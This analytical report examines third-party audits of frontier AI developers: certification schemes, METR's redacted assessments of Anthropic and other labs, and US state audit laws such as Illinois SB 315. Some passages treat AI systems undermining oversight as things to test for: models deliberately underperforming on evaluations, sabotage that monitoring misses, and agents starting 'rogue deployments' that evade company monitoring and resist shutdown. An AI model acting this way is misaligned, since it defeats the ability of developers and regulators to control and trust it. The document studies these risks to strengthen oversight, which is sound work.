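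The offering combines a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems, with a certificate called AIUC-1, which is specifically for AI agents and covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability and risks to society. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the certification body BSI, describes the procedure as combining adversarial testing with an audit. For the audit, BSI compares a company's policies, processes and controls with the scheme's requirements. According to the audit firm Sensiba, quarterly updates keep the standard in line with new research and real incidents involving AI.

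A company either earns AIUC-1 certification or doesn't, which is a clearer result than an assurance level, but it is harder to tell what the company has passed. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported in November that BlackLine had become the first platform for financial operations run by AI agents to earn AIUC-1. A finance department choosing software has good reason to care about that. But the certificate concerns BlackLine's product, and a customer can't infer from it how the developer of the underlying model tests for dangerous capabilities, or whether that developer would notice a model working against the developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

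Another concern is who accredits the auditors. AIUC accredits the firms that audit companies for AIUC-1, whereas certifiers for the main international standard on AI management need accreditation from a separate body. The AIUC-1 certificate still has some value because outside firms do the auditing, but this arrangement gives a lot of influence to one company that benefits when more businesses get certified.

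A similar list for frontier developers would be fairly easy to write for information security, because the field has decades of experience with what goes wrong and certificates such as ISO 27001 already exist. Nobody yet knows, however, which requirements would be enough to keep a model from escaping its developer's control. A fixed list could include sensible precautions, such as monitoring internal use, but a company that met all of them might still be unsafe.

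### Investigation without a verdict

Cotra's doubts about verifying company claims concern the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies also report scores on tests of whether their models behave well, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

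Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to produce evidence. An evaluator would start with a hypothesis that matters for the risk, for example that a company's monitoring would miss a certain kind of sabotage, and look for creative ways to test it. It would then write a report that includes as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. They would still have to trust that the evaluator hadn't lied, but they wouldn't have to rely on its judgement.

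Cotra expects three benefits from publishing evidence in this way. Companies would learn from each other in enough detail to copy what works, which is difficult now because competitors have legal and social reasons not to share details privately. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast development but would also suffer if it went wrong, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, since favoritism toward a company is harder to hide in a published method than in a one-line opinion. Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an imperfect example. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

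Under this approach, a company can't fail, because the evaluator doesn't set a pass mark. That is honest when nobody knows where the mark should be, but a board member or minister who wants to know whether to stop a release may get eighty pages of evidence and no answer. Companies could also welcome such reports because they don't end in a verdict. The approach also depends on what the evaluator can publish. A confidential audit opinion can at least inform a board, but much of the value Cotra describes is lost if outsiders can't see the evidence.

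Cotra's argument is less persuasive for simpler claims. An auditor can already verify whether a company ran a promised test before release, or whether only a certain group of employees can access the model weights. These claims are narrow but important, and checking them doesn't require a mature science of loss of control.

### Assessments "where appropriate"

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate" in a 2025 report on its members' approach. The report describes three purposes for these assessments. An assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, check the developer's conclusion using different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

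The report contains good technical advice. It warns, for example, against treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and against tests of biological knowledge that don't measure the ability to make a weapon. But it doesn't cover broader auditing or compliance with regulations, and it presents its contents as current and emerging practices that aren't binding. An assessor who only supplies extra staff isn't checking the company, but the company could still truthfully say that a third party took part.

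"Where appropriate" lets the company decide whether and when to invite an assessor, for what purpose, and how deep the assessment should go. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model near one might need more. This is a reasonable way to use scarce expertise, but it relies on the company knowing how close the model is. If the company's tests make the model look further from the threshold than it is, the company will see little need for an outside assessor when one would be most useful. A fixed rule, such as an outside test of every new frontier model, would waste some effort on harmless models but would catch more of these mistakes.

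### One test result, four conclusions

Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of 200 difficult hacking tasks. A new model completes 94 of them, or 47%, and the company releases it without the stronger safeguards. An outside auditor repeats the test and gets the same score.

Despite this result, the model may already be over the threshold. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 54%.

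An auditor that verifies claims would word its conclusion according to the assurance level. At AAL-1, it might report that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that the model could complete half the tasks, and that it relied on the company to supply the right version. At AAL-2, it could add that the released model is the one it tested, that it found no sign of deliberate underperformance, and that staff followed the release rule. At AAL-3, it could also say that the company was not hiding a more capable model. The score is 47% each time, but at each higher level the auditor has ruled out more reasons the score could be misleading. A good auditor would also report the margin of error.

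A compliance reviewer would find the company compliant, because it ran the required test and the framework required nothing more for a score below the threshold. If the company had set the threshold at 40%, the same score would have put it in breach. If the framework had used only the phrase "substantial help to attackers", the reviewer might have been unable to tell whether the company had complied.

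The score matters to a certifier only if it is on the list of requirements. If the requirement were a score below 50%, the model would pass, and its certificate would look the same as that of a model that completed ten tasks. A certifier using AIUC-1 would assess an agent that a business had built on the model. It would focus more on how the agent behaves under attack and how the business controls it, and it might never consider the 47% score.

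An investigator following Cotra's advice would publish the score with its margin of error and then try to explain it. They would ask whether the model failed the other 106 tasks because it lacked a skill or because it ran out of time, whether it does better with better tools, and how the previous model scored. If extra time raised the score to 60%, most readers would conclude that the threshold had offered little protection. The investigator would leave that conclusion to readers, and the company could keep selling the model while they argued about it.

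So the company could announce that it had passed an independent compliance review while an investigator's report on the same model gave outsiders good reason to worry, and both auditors would have done their jobs properly. The Frontier Model Forum gives replicating a result just below a threshold as an example of a helpful outside check, but under its approach the company would have decided whether anyone outside repeated the test.

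### Whether standards or audits should come first

Some people want to settle the standards before asking auditors for verdicts. If each auditor decides for itself what risk is acceptable, a company can look for a lenient one, and can dismiss a bad verdict as one firm's opinion. The Frontier Model Forum admits that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. The trial in Gujarat also supports settling standards first, because a fixed legal limit made false reports easier to expose. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favor audits, agree that auditors need meaningful standards and that companies need strong incentives to meet them.

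The case for starting with audits is that nobody can write good standards without knowing what companies do and how well it works. Outside checks provide some of that knowledge. For example, repeating a test can reveal that the score depends on small changes in wording, which anyone setting a threshold should know. Homewood and colleagues want reviewers to list vague commitments, and that list would be close to a first draft of a better framework. Waiting for complete standards could also mean waiting forever, since committees often take years to update a standard and AI can change greatly within months. Accountants are still revising their own standards. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reported in October that the AICPA had opened a public consultation on the SOC 2 criteria.

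Learning from audits carries the risk that early habits become the standard. Brundage and colleagues point out that early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure can shape what formal oversight can realistically demand later. If the first auditors accept three weeks of testing and rely on the company's statements for everything else, a regulator who later asks for six months and the training logs will seem unreasonable. Companies negotiate the terms of these first audits, so they strongly influence what becomes normal. Rigid standards have a similar problem, because companies may learn to meet them without reducing the risk.

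Cotra's order of evidence, then standards, then verification seems right for loss of control, where even the measurements are disputed, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everything. Auditors can already judge information security and whether staff followed a release procedure, and delaying those checks until the harder science matures would not make anyone safer.

This matters for the companies that may hire auditors under the White House accord before settling their own minimum standards. An auditor starting that early could gather evidence, check the claims that are specific enough to check, and report which controls are too vaguely defined to assess. A general opinion that the controls work would be premature. To find out when such opinions deserve more trust, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several auditors the same evidence and seeing whether they reach similar conclusions.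 Until they usually do, whether a company passes may depend as much on which auditor it chose as on how safe it is.

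## What auditors may publish

An auditor's agreement with the company largely determines who can read the audit's conclusion and how much of the reasoning they can check. The company's managers, its board, a government and the public may each get a different version. Some readers get only the verdict, while others also get the evidence or a description of the conditions under which the auditor worked.

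Engineers need the details of a fault to fix it, and a board committee needs enough evidence to overrule the managers responsible. Outsiders mostly need to know how far to trust the auditor. They can judge that better from the conditions under which the auditor worked than from the verdict alone, and companies have little excuse for keeping those conditions secret.

### Vetoes, redactions and delays

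A veto lets a company stop a report from being published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* describes earlier arrangements that came close to this, requiring METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. Vetoes can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. If evaluators write ten reports and companies block the three least favorable, the public reads seven accurate reports and gets too positive a picture of the industry.

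A redaction right is weaker than a veto because the rest of the report still appears, but how much weaker depends on its wording. A company has to persuade the auditor if it may only request redactions, but not if it may require them. The permitted grounds for redaction can also be very broad. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company that may redact any non-public information could remove nearly all the evidence for the report's verdict.

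OpenAI may ask its assessors to delay publication as well as to redact material. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a hole in a monitoring system that OpenAI needs a few weeks to close. But if the report describes a problem with a model that OpenAI plans to release a week later, a two-month delay would keep the public from learning of the problem until the model was already in use.

Some auditors also have the right to say that the company removed something. At Anthropic, METR may disclose whether the company used its redaction right and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. Such a notice keeps readers from mistaking the remaining evidence for all of it, though they still don't know whether the missing material would have made them more or less worried. The right may also discourage redactions, since a company would not want an auditor to report that it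 had removed most of the evidence.

A report with no redactions can still leave a lot out, and readers can't see where material is missing as they can with a blacked-out paragraph. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI doing research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section, but the section's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey that the company only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying material out.

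### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

| Arrangement | What the company may keep out | What the auditor may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information; Anthropic cannot veto a report | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential evidence, at OpenAI's request, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the access rules limited its work |
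| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI refused |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, with four companies | Non-public information about itself; each company could also withdraw silently | That redactions mattered, where METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |

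Apollo's agreement is the only one in the table that expressly forbids redacting findings because they are unfavourable. This protection is valuable but may be hard for Apollo to enforce. If Apollo discovered a type of sabotage that OpenAI's monitoring usually misses, OpenAI couldn't ask Apollo to remove the finding for being embarrassing, but it could argue that the details would help an attacker, and it might be right. Apollo could then still publish its conclusion that the monitoring has a serious weakness, but readers would have to take Apollo's word for how serious.

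OpenAI must also attest to any statement by its staff, such as an engineer's claim that colleagues skipped a safety check, before Apollo can use it. The rule guards against publishing gossip or a misunderstanding as fact. But it also gives OpenAI control over testimony against itself, so Apollo would do better to look for evidence of the skipped check in the logs.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models limits Transluce more than the redactions, which it can appeal. If an internal-only model deceives its users more often than the released models do, the board committee will learn this from the complete findings, but the public won't. Transluce could say that the restrictions affected its conclusions, but readers would have to guess how. The announced terms don't specify whether Transluce could publish the results if OpenAI later released the model.

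### METR's reports in the spring of 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks in February and March. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down.

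METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR was unusually frank about the weaknesses of this process. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without METR telling the public. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't always note the removals because it considered the details inessential. It set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it didn't consider solidly defensible or particularly relevant. METR explained that its work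 relies on strong relationships with companies.

METR followed good practice in leaving out a claim it couldn't defend, but because it also avoided comparisons, a reader of the report can't easily tell whether one of the four companies was much more careless than the others. That is what a regulator or a customer would most like to know. METR stands by its conclusions and wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

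That month METR also published a harsh judgement of a single company. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The staff survey behind the conclusion was too small and its answer options too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

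Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the report it had originally received and one that anticipated the changes. METR recommended that readers use the original review and listed the differences in an appendix. This is a good answer to the worry that companies will fix problems before publication and leave readers thinking there never were any, because Anthropic could correct its report while the public could still see METR's original objections.

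### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. A small team worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, using records and interviews. According to Brinsa, the team got more access than METR had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

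Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as a programming problem with a set of tests. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business wrote in a letter to a committee of British MPs that the company broadly agrees with the conclusions (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

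The public part of METR's argument centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found scores rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

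It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

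The benchmark figures alone make a doubling plausible but far from certain, because at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR also drew on evidence that readers can't see.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

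The redacted analysis of bottlenecks may matter most for judging what happens next. If experiments have to wait for chips, an AI that writes code faster won't speed up research much further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on whether AI will soon drive its own improvement, says one of METR's central conclusions is that it observed no bottleneck, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Readers therefore have little evidence about whether the acceleration will continue.

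Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. METR's researchers may well believe that, but they also warned that much of the unpublished evidence was open to several interpretations, so it might not settle the matter.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them.

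In October, Anthropic had described the redactions it could require from METR as narrow. Each one may have been narrow, in that it removed a particular sensitive fact, but together they removed most of what had persuaded the auditor. A rule about individual redactions doesn't limit the total, so a company could probably follow it and still make a report almost impossible to check.

Anthropic's formal terms in November were in some ways better than those of the *Frontier Risk Report*, since METR had a clear right to disclose the effect of redactions. Yet the public saw less of the important evidence. In the spring, METR had reported that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because evidence about whether agents could escape a company's monitoring is sensitive, but evidence about how a company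 speeds up its research is close to its most valuable trade secrets.

Readers of the November assessment also didn't learn how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, because the company dropped a planned check of this midway through the study. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic had no finding to redact. METR was free to describe the conditions of its work, so the public at least knows that Anthropic had planned the check. METR also used this freedom to disclose that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

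### The factor of two

METR's other report of 5 November showed that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report expressed more confidence than the private version that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) had reported the public version on 14 August.

Anthropic could have treated the private wording as non-public information and tried to keep it out of METR's review. METR's publication of the comparison counts in Anthropic's favour and shows why it is useful for outsiders to read private documents. But the correction came nearly three months late, and until then officials and journalists who relied on the public report had a more definite statement than the company's own analysis supported. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its former rate, it made about six months' worth of progress at the old rate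 in that time.

METR described all the redactions that were important to this review. The review called it only plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. After reading the acceleration assessment and Anthropic's safety framework, Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The report was heavily redacted, but it still gave readers enough information to argue about the threshold.

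### Publishing the evidence or protecting it

The best argument for publishing evidence is that auditors make mistakes too. METR found the miscounted survey response because it could compare Anthropic's summary with the underlying data. Nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's use of the redacted evidence in the same way, which is part of Cotra's case for publishing evidence.

Cotra also hopes that published evidence will help companies copy each other's methods, while Anthropic redacted evidence partly because it fears such copying. Both positions can be reasonable because they concern different methods. Everyone is probably safer if a rival copies Anthropic's way of monitoring its agents, but the race speeds up if the rival copies a technique for training models faster. METR's November study was largely about the speed of research, so Anthropic had a better case for secrecy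 than it would in a study of its safeguards.

It is still hard to tell how much of the secrecy serves safety, because keeping a training technique from rivals also protects Anthropic's profits. White gives both reasons in one sentence of the letter, calling the information highly commercially sensitive and adding that it could accelerate other developers. A description of a technique would help a rival more than an overall estimate of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, although the estimate might persuade a rival to invest more in similar work. The public can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each type.

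METR can help readers by giving its own opinion of a company's redactions, as it did in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). After reading the report with and without the redactions, METR found them justified on balance and accurately marked. An opinion like this reveals no secrets, but it lets readers know whether someone who has seen the missing passages thinks the company's reasons were good. However, METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

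Security is a strong reason to withhold details that would help attackers, at least until the company fixes the weakness. Auditors can also be targets. In one of the two incidents that METR (2026) disclosed, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. These incidents are a reason to limit who holds an unredacted report, but a weak reason to withhold harmless evidence from the public.

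Companies might also refuse audits if they couldn't control what auditors published. Nobody knows how often this would happen, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate the risk when they negotiate. But METR clearly took the possibility seriously when it offered four companies the option to withdraw silently. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in November, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. That seems right for a voluntary arrangement, but the argument would be much weaker if the law required companies to admit auditors.

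### The request from Parliament

Evidence that is too sensitive for the public might still be suitable for a legislature. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

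Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with each other above public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on the reason Anthropic gave, because rivals would not learn anything from a copy that stayed confidential. The committee might leak it, and every additional copy makes a leak more likely. A more practical difficulty is that MPs would need expert help to judge whether METR had interpreted training metrics correctly. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, with which it already works, read the full report and advise the committee on whether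 METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) nine days before Byrne's first request. The report lists a lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps it identified. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows about the acceleration of its research.

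## What must happen after a bad finding in the United States

If an auditor finds a frontier AI company's safeguards inadequate, someone with power over the company still has to make it respond. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires these companies to hire an outside auditor for catastrophic risks or to act on what the auditor finds. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further.

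### Who has to act

Six things can follow a bad finding. They run from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Nothing changes. The company reads the report and carries on, as it could under the White House accord, which has no penalties.
2. The board takes an interest. The auditor needs a way to reach the directors without going through managers, and the directors have to be willing to overrule those managers.
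3. The public finds out. The auditor needs the right to publish, and customers, employees or journalists have to care enough to put pressure on the company.
4. The company loses insurance or contracts. An insurer or customer has to make its business conditional on a good report.
5. The company pays a fine. Legislators have to create a duty, and a regulator or attorney general has to prove that the company breached it.
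6. The company has to stop a release or a training run. A government needs the legal power to order this and officials who are prepared to use it.

The list is ordered by how much choice the company has left, not by how much each consequence would hurt it. Losing a large government contract would hurt OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. That consequence may also be easier to arrange, since the customer only needs a clause in the contract. *AI Audits*, a 2025 legal memo comparing audit rules for frontier models, lists insurers among the readers who would trust an outside report more than a company's own. But an insurer can't put pressure on a company that doesn't need its coverage.

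### How audit clauses fared in the states

State legislators have tried since 2024 to make audits compulsory, and most of their clauses did not survive.

| Bill | Audit clause | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yearly audit of compliance with the bill, from 2026 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Yearly audit from 2030, in early drafts only | In force since January 2026, without audits |
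| New York RAISE Act | Yearly audit, in early drafts only | Takes effect in 2027, without audits |
| Illinois HB 3506 | Yearly audit of compliance with the company's own safety protocol | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Much the same as HB 3506, from 2026 | Not law by July 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance with the act's main section | Law, with audits from 2028 |

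SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an auditor every year. The auditor would have listed any breaches, assessed the developer's internal controls and signed the results. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress should set such rules, while Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it mainly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them.

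After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Its final report recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Early drafts of the next bill, SB 53, included a yearly audit by a qualified outsider with access to "all materials reasonably necessary", and a summary for the attorney general within 30 days. Legislators deleted the audit requirement on 2 September 2025, even though it would not have applied until 2030. *AI Audits* attributes such deletions to a wish to ease the bills' passage. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about a week later, and Newsom signed it that month. Developers now have to publish a safety framework and follow it, but no outsider has to confirm that they do.

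New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit requirement between drafts. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly, originally listed third-party review of safety plans among four things that AI companies should do. Draft A6453-A required a yearly audit, a review of internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor, but the next draft, A6453-B, had none of these.

Accounts differ about when and why the clause was removed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York passed the requirement, then removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. MultiState dates the deletion to an earlier amendment. This seems right, because *AI Audits* described A6453-B as lacking an audit clause in September, and New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) identifies A6453-B as the version signed in December.

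The advertising campaign against New York's RAISE Act can't explain why the bill lost its audit clause, although quieter lobbying earlier in the year might. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* dates most of the advertising to the summer of 2025, when legislators had already passed the bill without audits. The ads came from the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In them, the group called the bill bad for startups and warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of technology jobs. It spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

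The later campaign had a better chance of influencing the penalties. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with text almost identical to SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations that followed. The bill had lost its auditor requirement before it passed, and the compromise then removed or weakened most of its strongest consequences. It dropped a ban on releasing a model that its developer had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

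Illinois and Michigan kept their audit clauses longer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), also called HB 3506, would have required an audit by "a reputable third-party auditor" at least once every calendar year. The auditor would have reported where the company broke its own protocol and where the protocol was too unclear to tell whether it had. Michigan's bill also required the auditor to have experts in both corporate compliance and AI model safety. Both bills gave the attorney general access to unredacted reports and set fines of up to $1 million for breaching the audit rules. Michigan had not enacted its bill when Levi, Ridgway and colleagues described Illinois as the only state with an audit requirement for frontier developers in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

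### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said it aimed to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

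The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has an audit clause for developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may require that they be read on site and restrict note-taking.

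The act's main section covers the company's promises in its framework, but it also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It allows redactions in public documents only where necessary for a listed reason, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section could therefore examine whether a company had described a risk honestly and whether it had redacted too much. METR did some of this at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic let it.

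The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If the auditor finds that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general, who alone can sue under the act, can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

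These fines are small. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum first fine is less than one day's revenue, and the leading companies earn far more. A fine might still matter because it would come with a public lawsuit, in which the attorney general could cite the company's own auditor.

No one can use the act to stop a release. The closest it comes is requiring a company's framework to explain how the company weighs its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company that released a model above some threshold could be liable for a fine if it had promised not to, but probably not if it had promised only to consider the matter carefully.

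The final text is also weaker than HB 3506 in two ways. The auditor no longer has to list unclear promises, and when the attorney general asks to see the report, the company may make the same redactions as it may for the public. The attorney general could therefore have to build a case from a report with its most damaging evidence redacted. The act exempts unredacted copies held by the attorney general from freedom of information requests, but it doesn't require the company to hand them over.

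Staff who know about a problem may also be unsure whether they can tell the auditor. The act protects safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority or particular people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. OpenAI's dispute with three researchers over contact with METR would have given legislators good reason to add auditors.

### When few employers publish an audit

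New York City already requires audits of a different kind of AI, the automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later violations up to $1,500.

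For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as job applicants would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The rules cover only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.

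In almost all the published audits, each group's selection rate was at least 80% of the rate for the most selected group, which is a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. This could mean that most hiring tools are fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply to it. Either choice would have kept the bad audit off their websites.

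The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received two about these tools in two years, probably partly because applicants often don't know that software rejected them. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

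Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Computing power and revenue are easier to verify than how much a manager relies on software, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. Because the law covers only a handful of companies, a missing report will be easy to notice. But Illinois officials will need enough expertise to recognise an audit that left out the important questions. In New York City, the officials and the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and reached very different numbers.

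### OpenAI's blueprint

Three federal proposals from 2026 give auditors and the government different powers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) treats the laws in California, New York and Illinois as an emerging consensus that Congress should adopt nationally. States would then lose the power to regulate the same risks. This may help explain why OpenAI did not join the lobbying against the Illinois bill, since a state law it can accept is also a useful model for a federal one. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile helped fund a political group that campaigned against Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor.

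Under the blueprint, a private auditor would check each year whether a large developer complied with its safety framework and other legal duties. Separately, private assessors certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would periodically examine matters such as security, internal use of models and progress towards AI that improves itself. CAISI would also have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

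Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend changes after a bad evaluation but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could still release the model. A bad finding would therefore affect the release mainly through publicity. OpenAI also wants penalties for companies that break their reporting and safety duties, and opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

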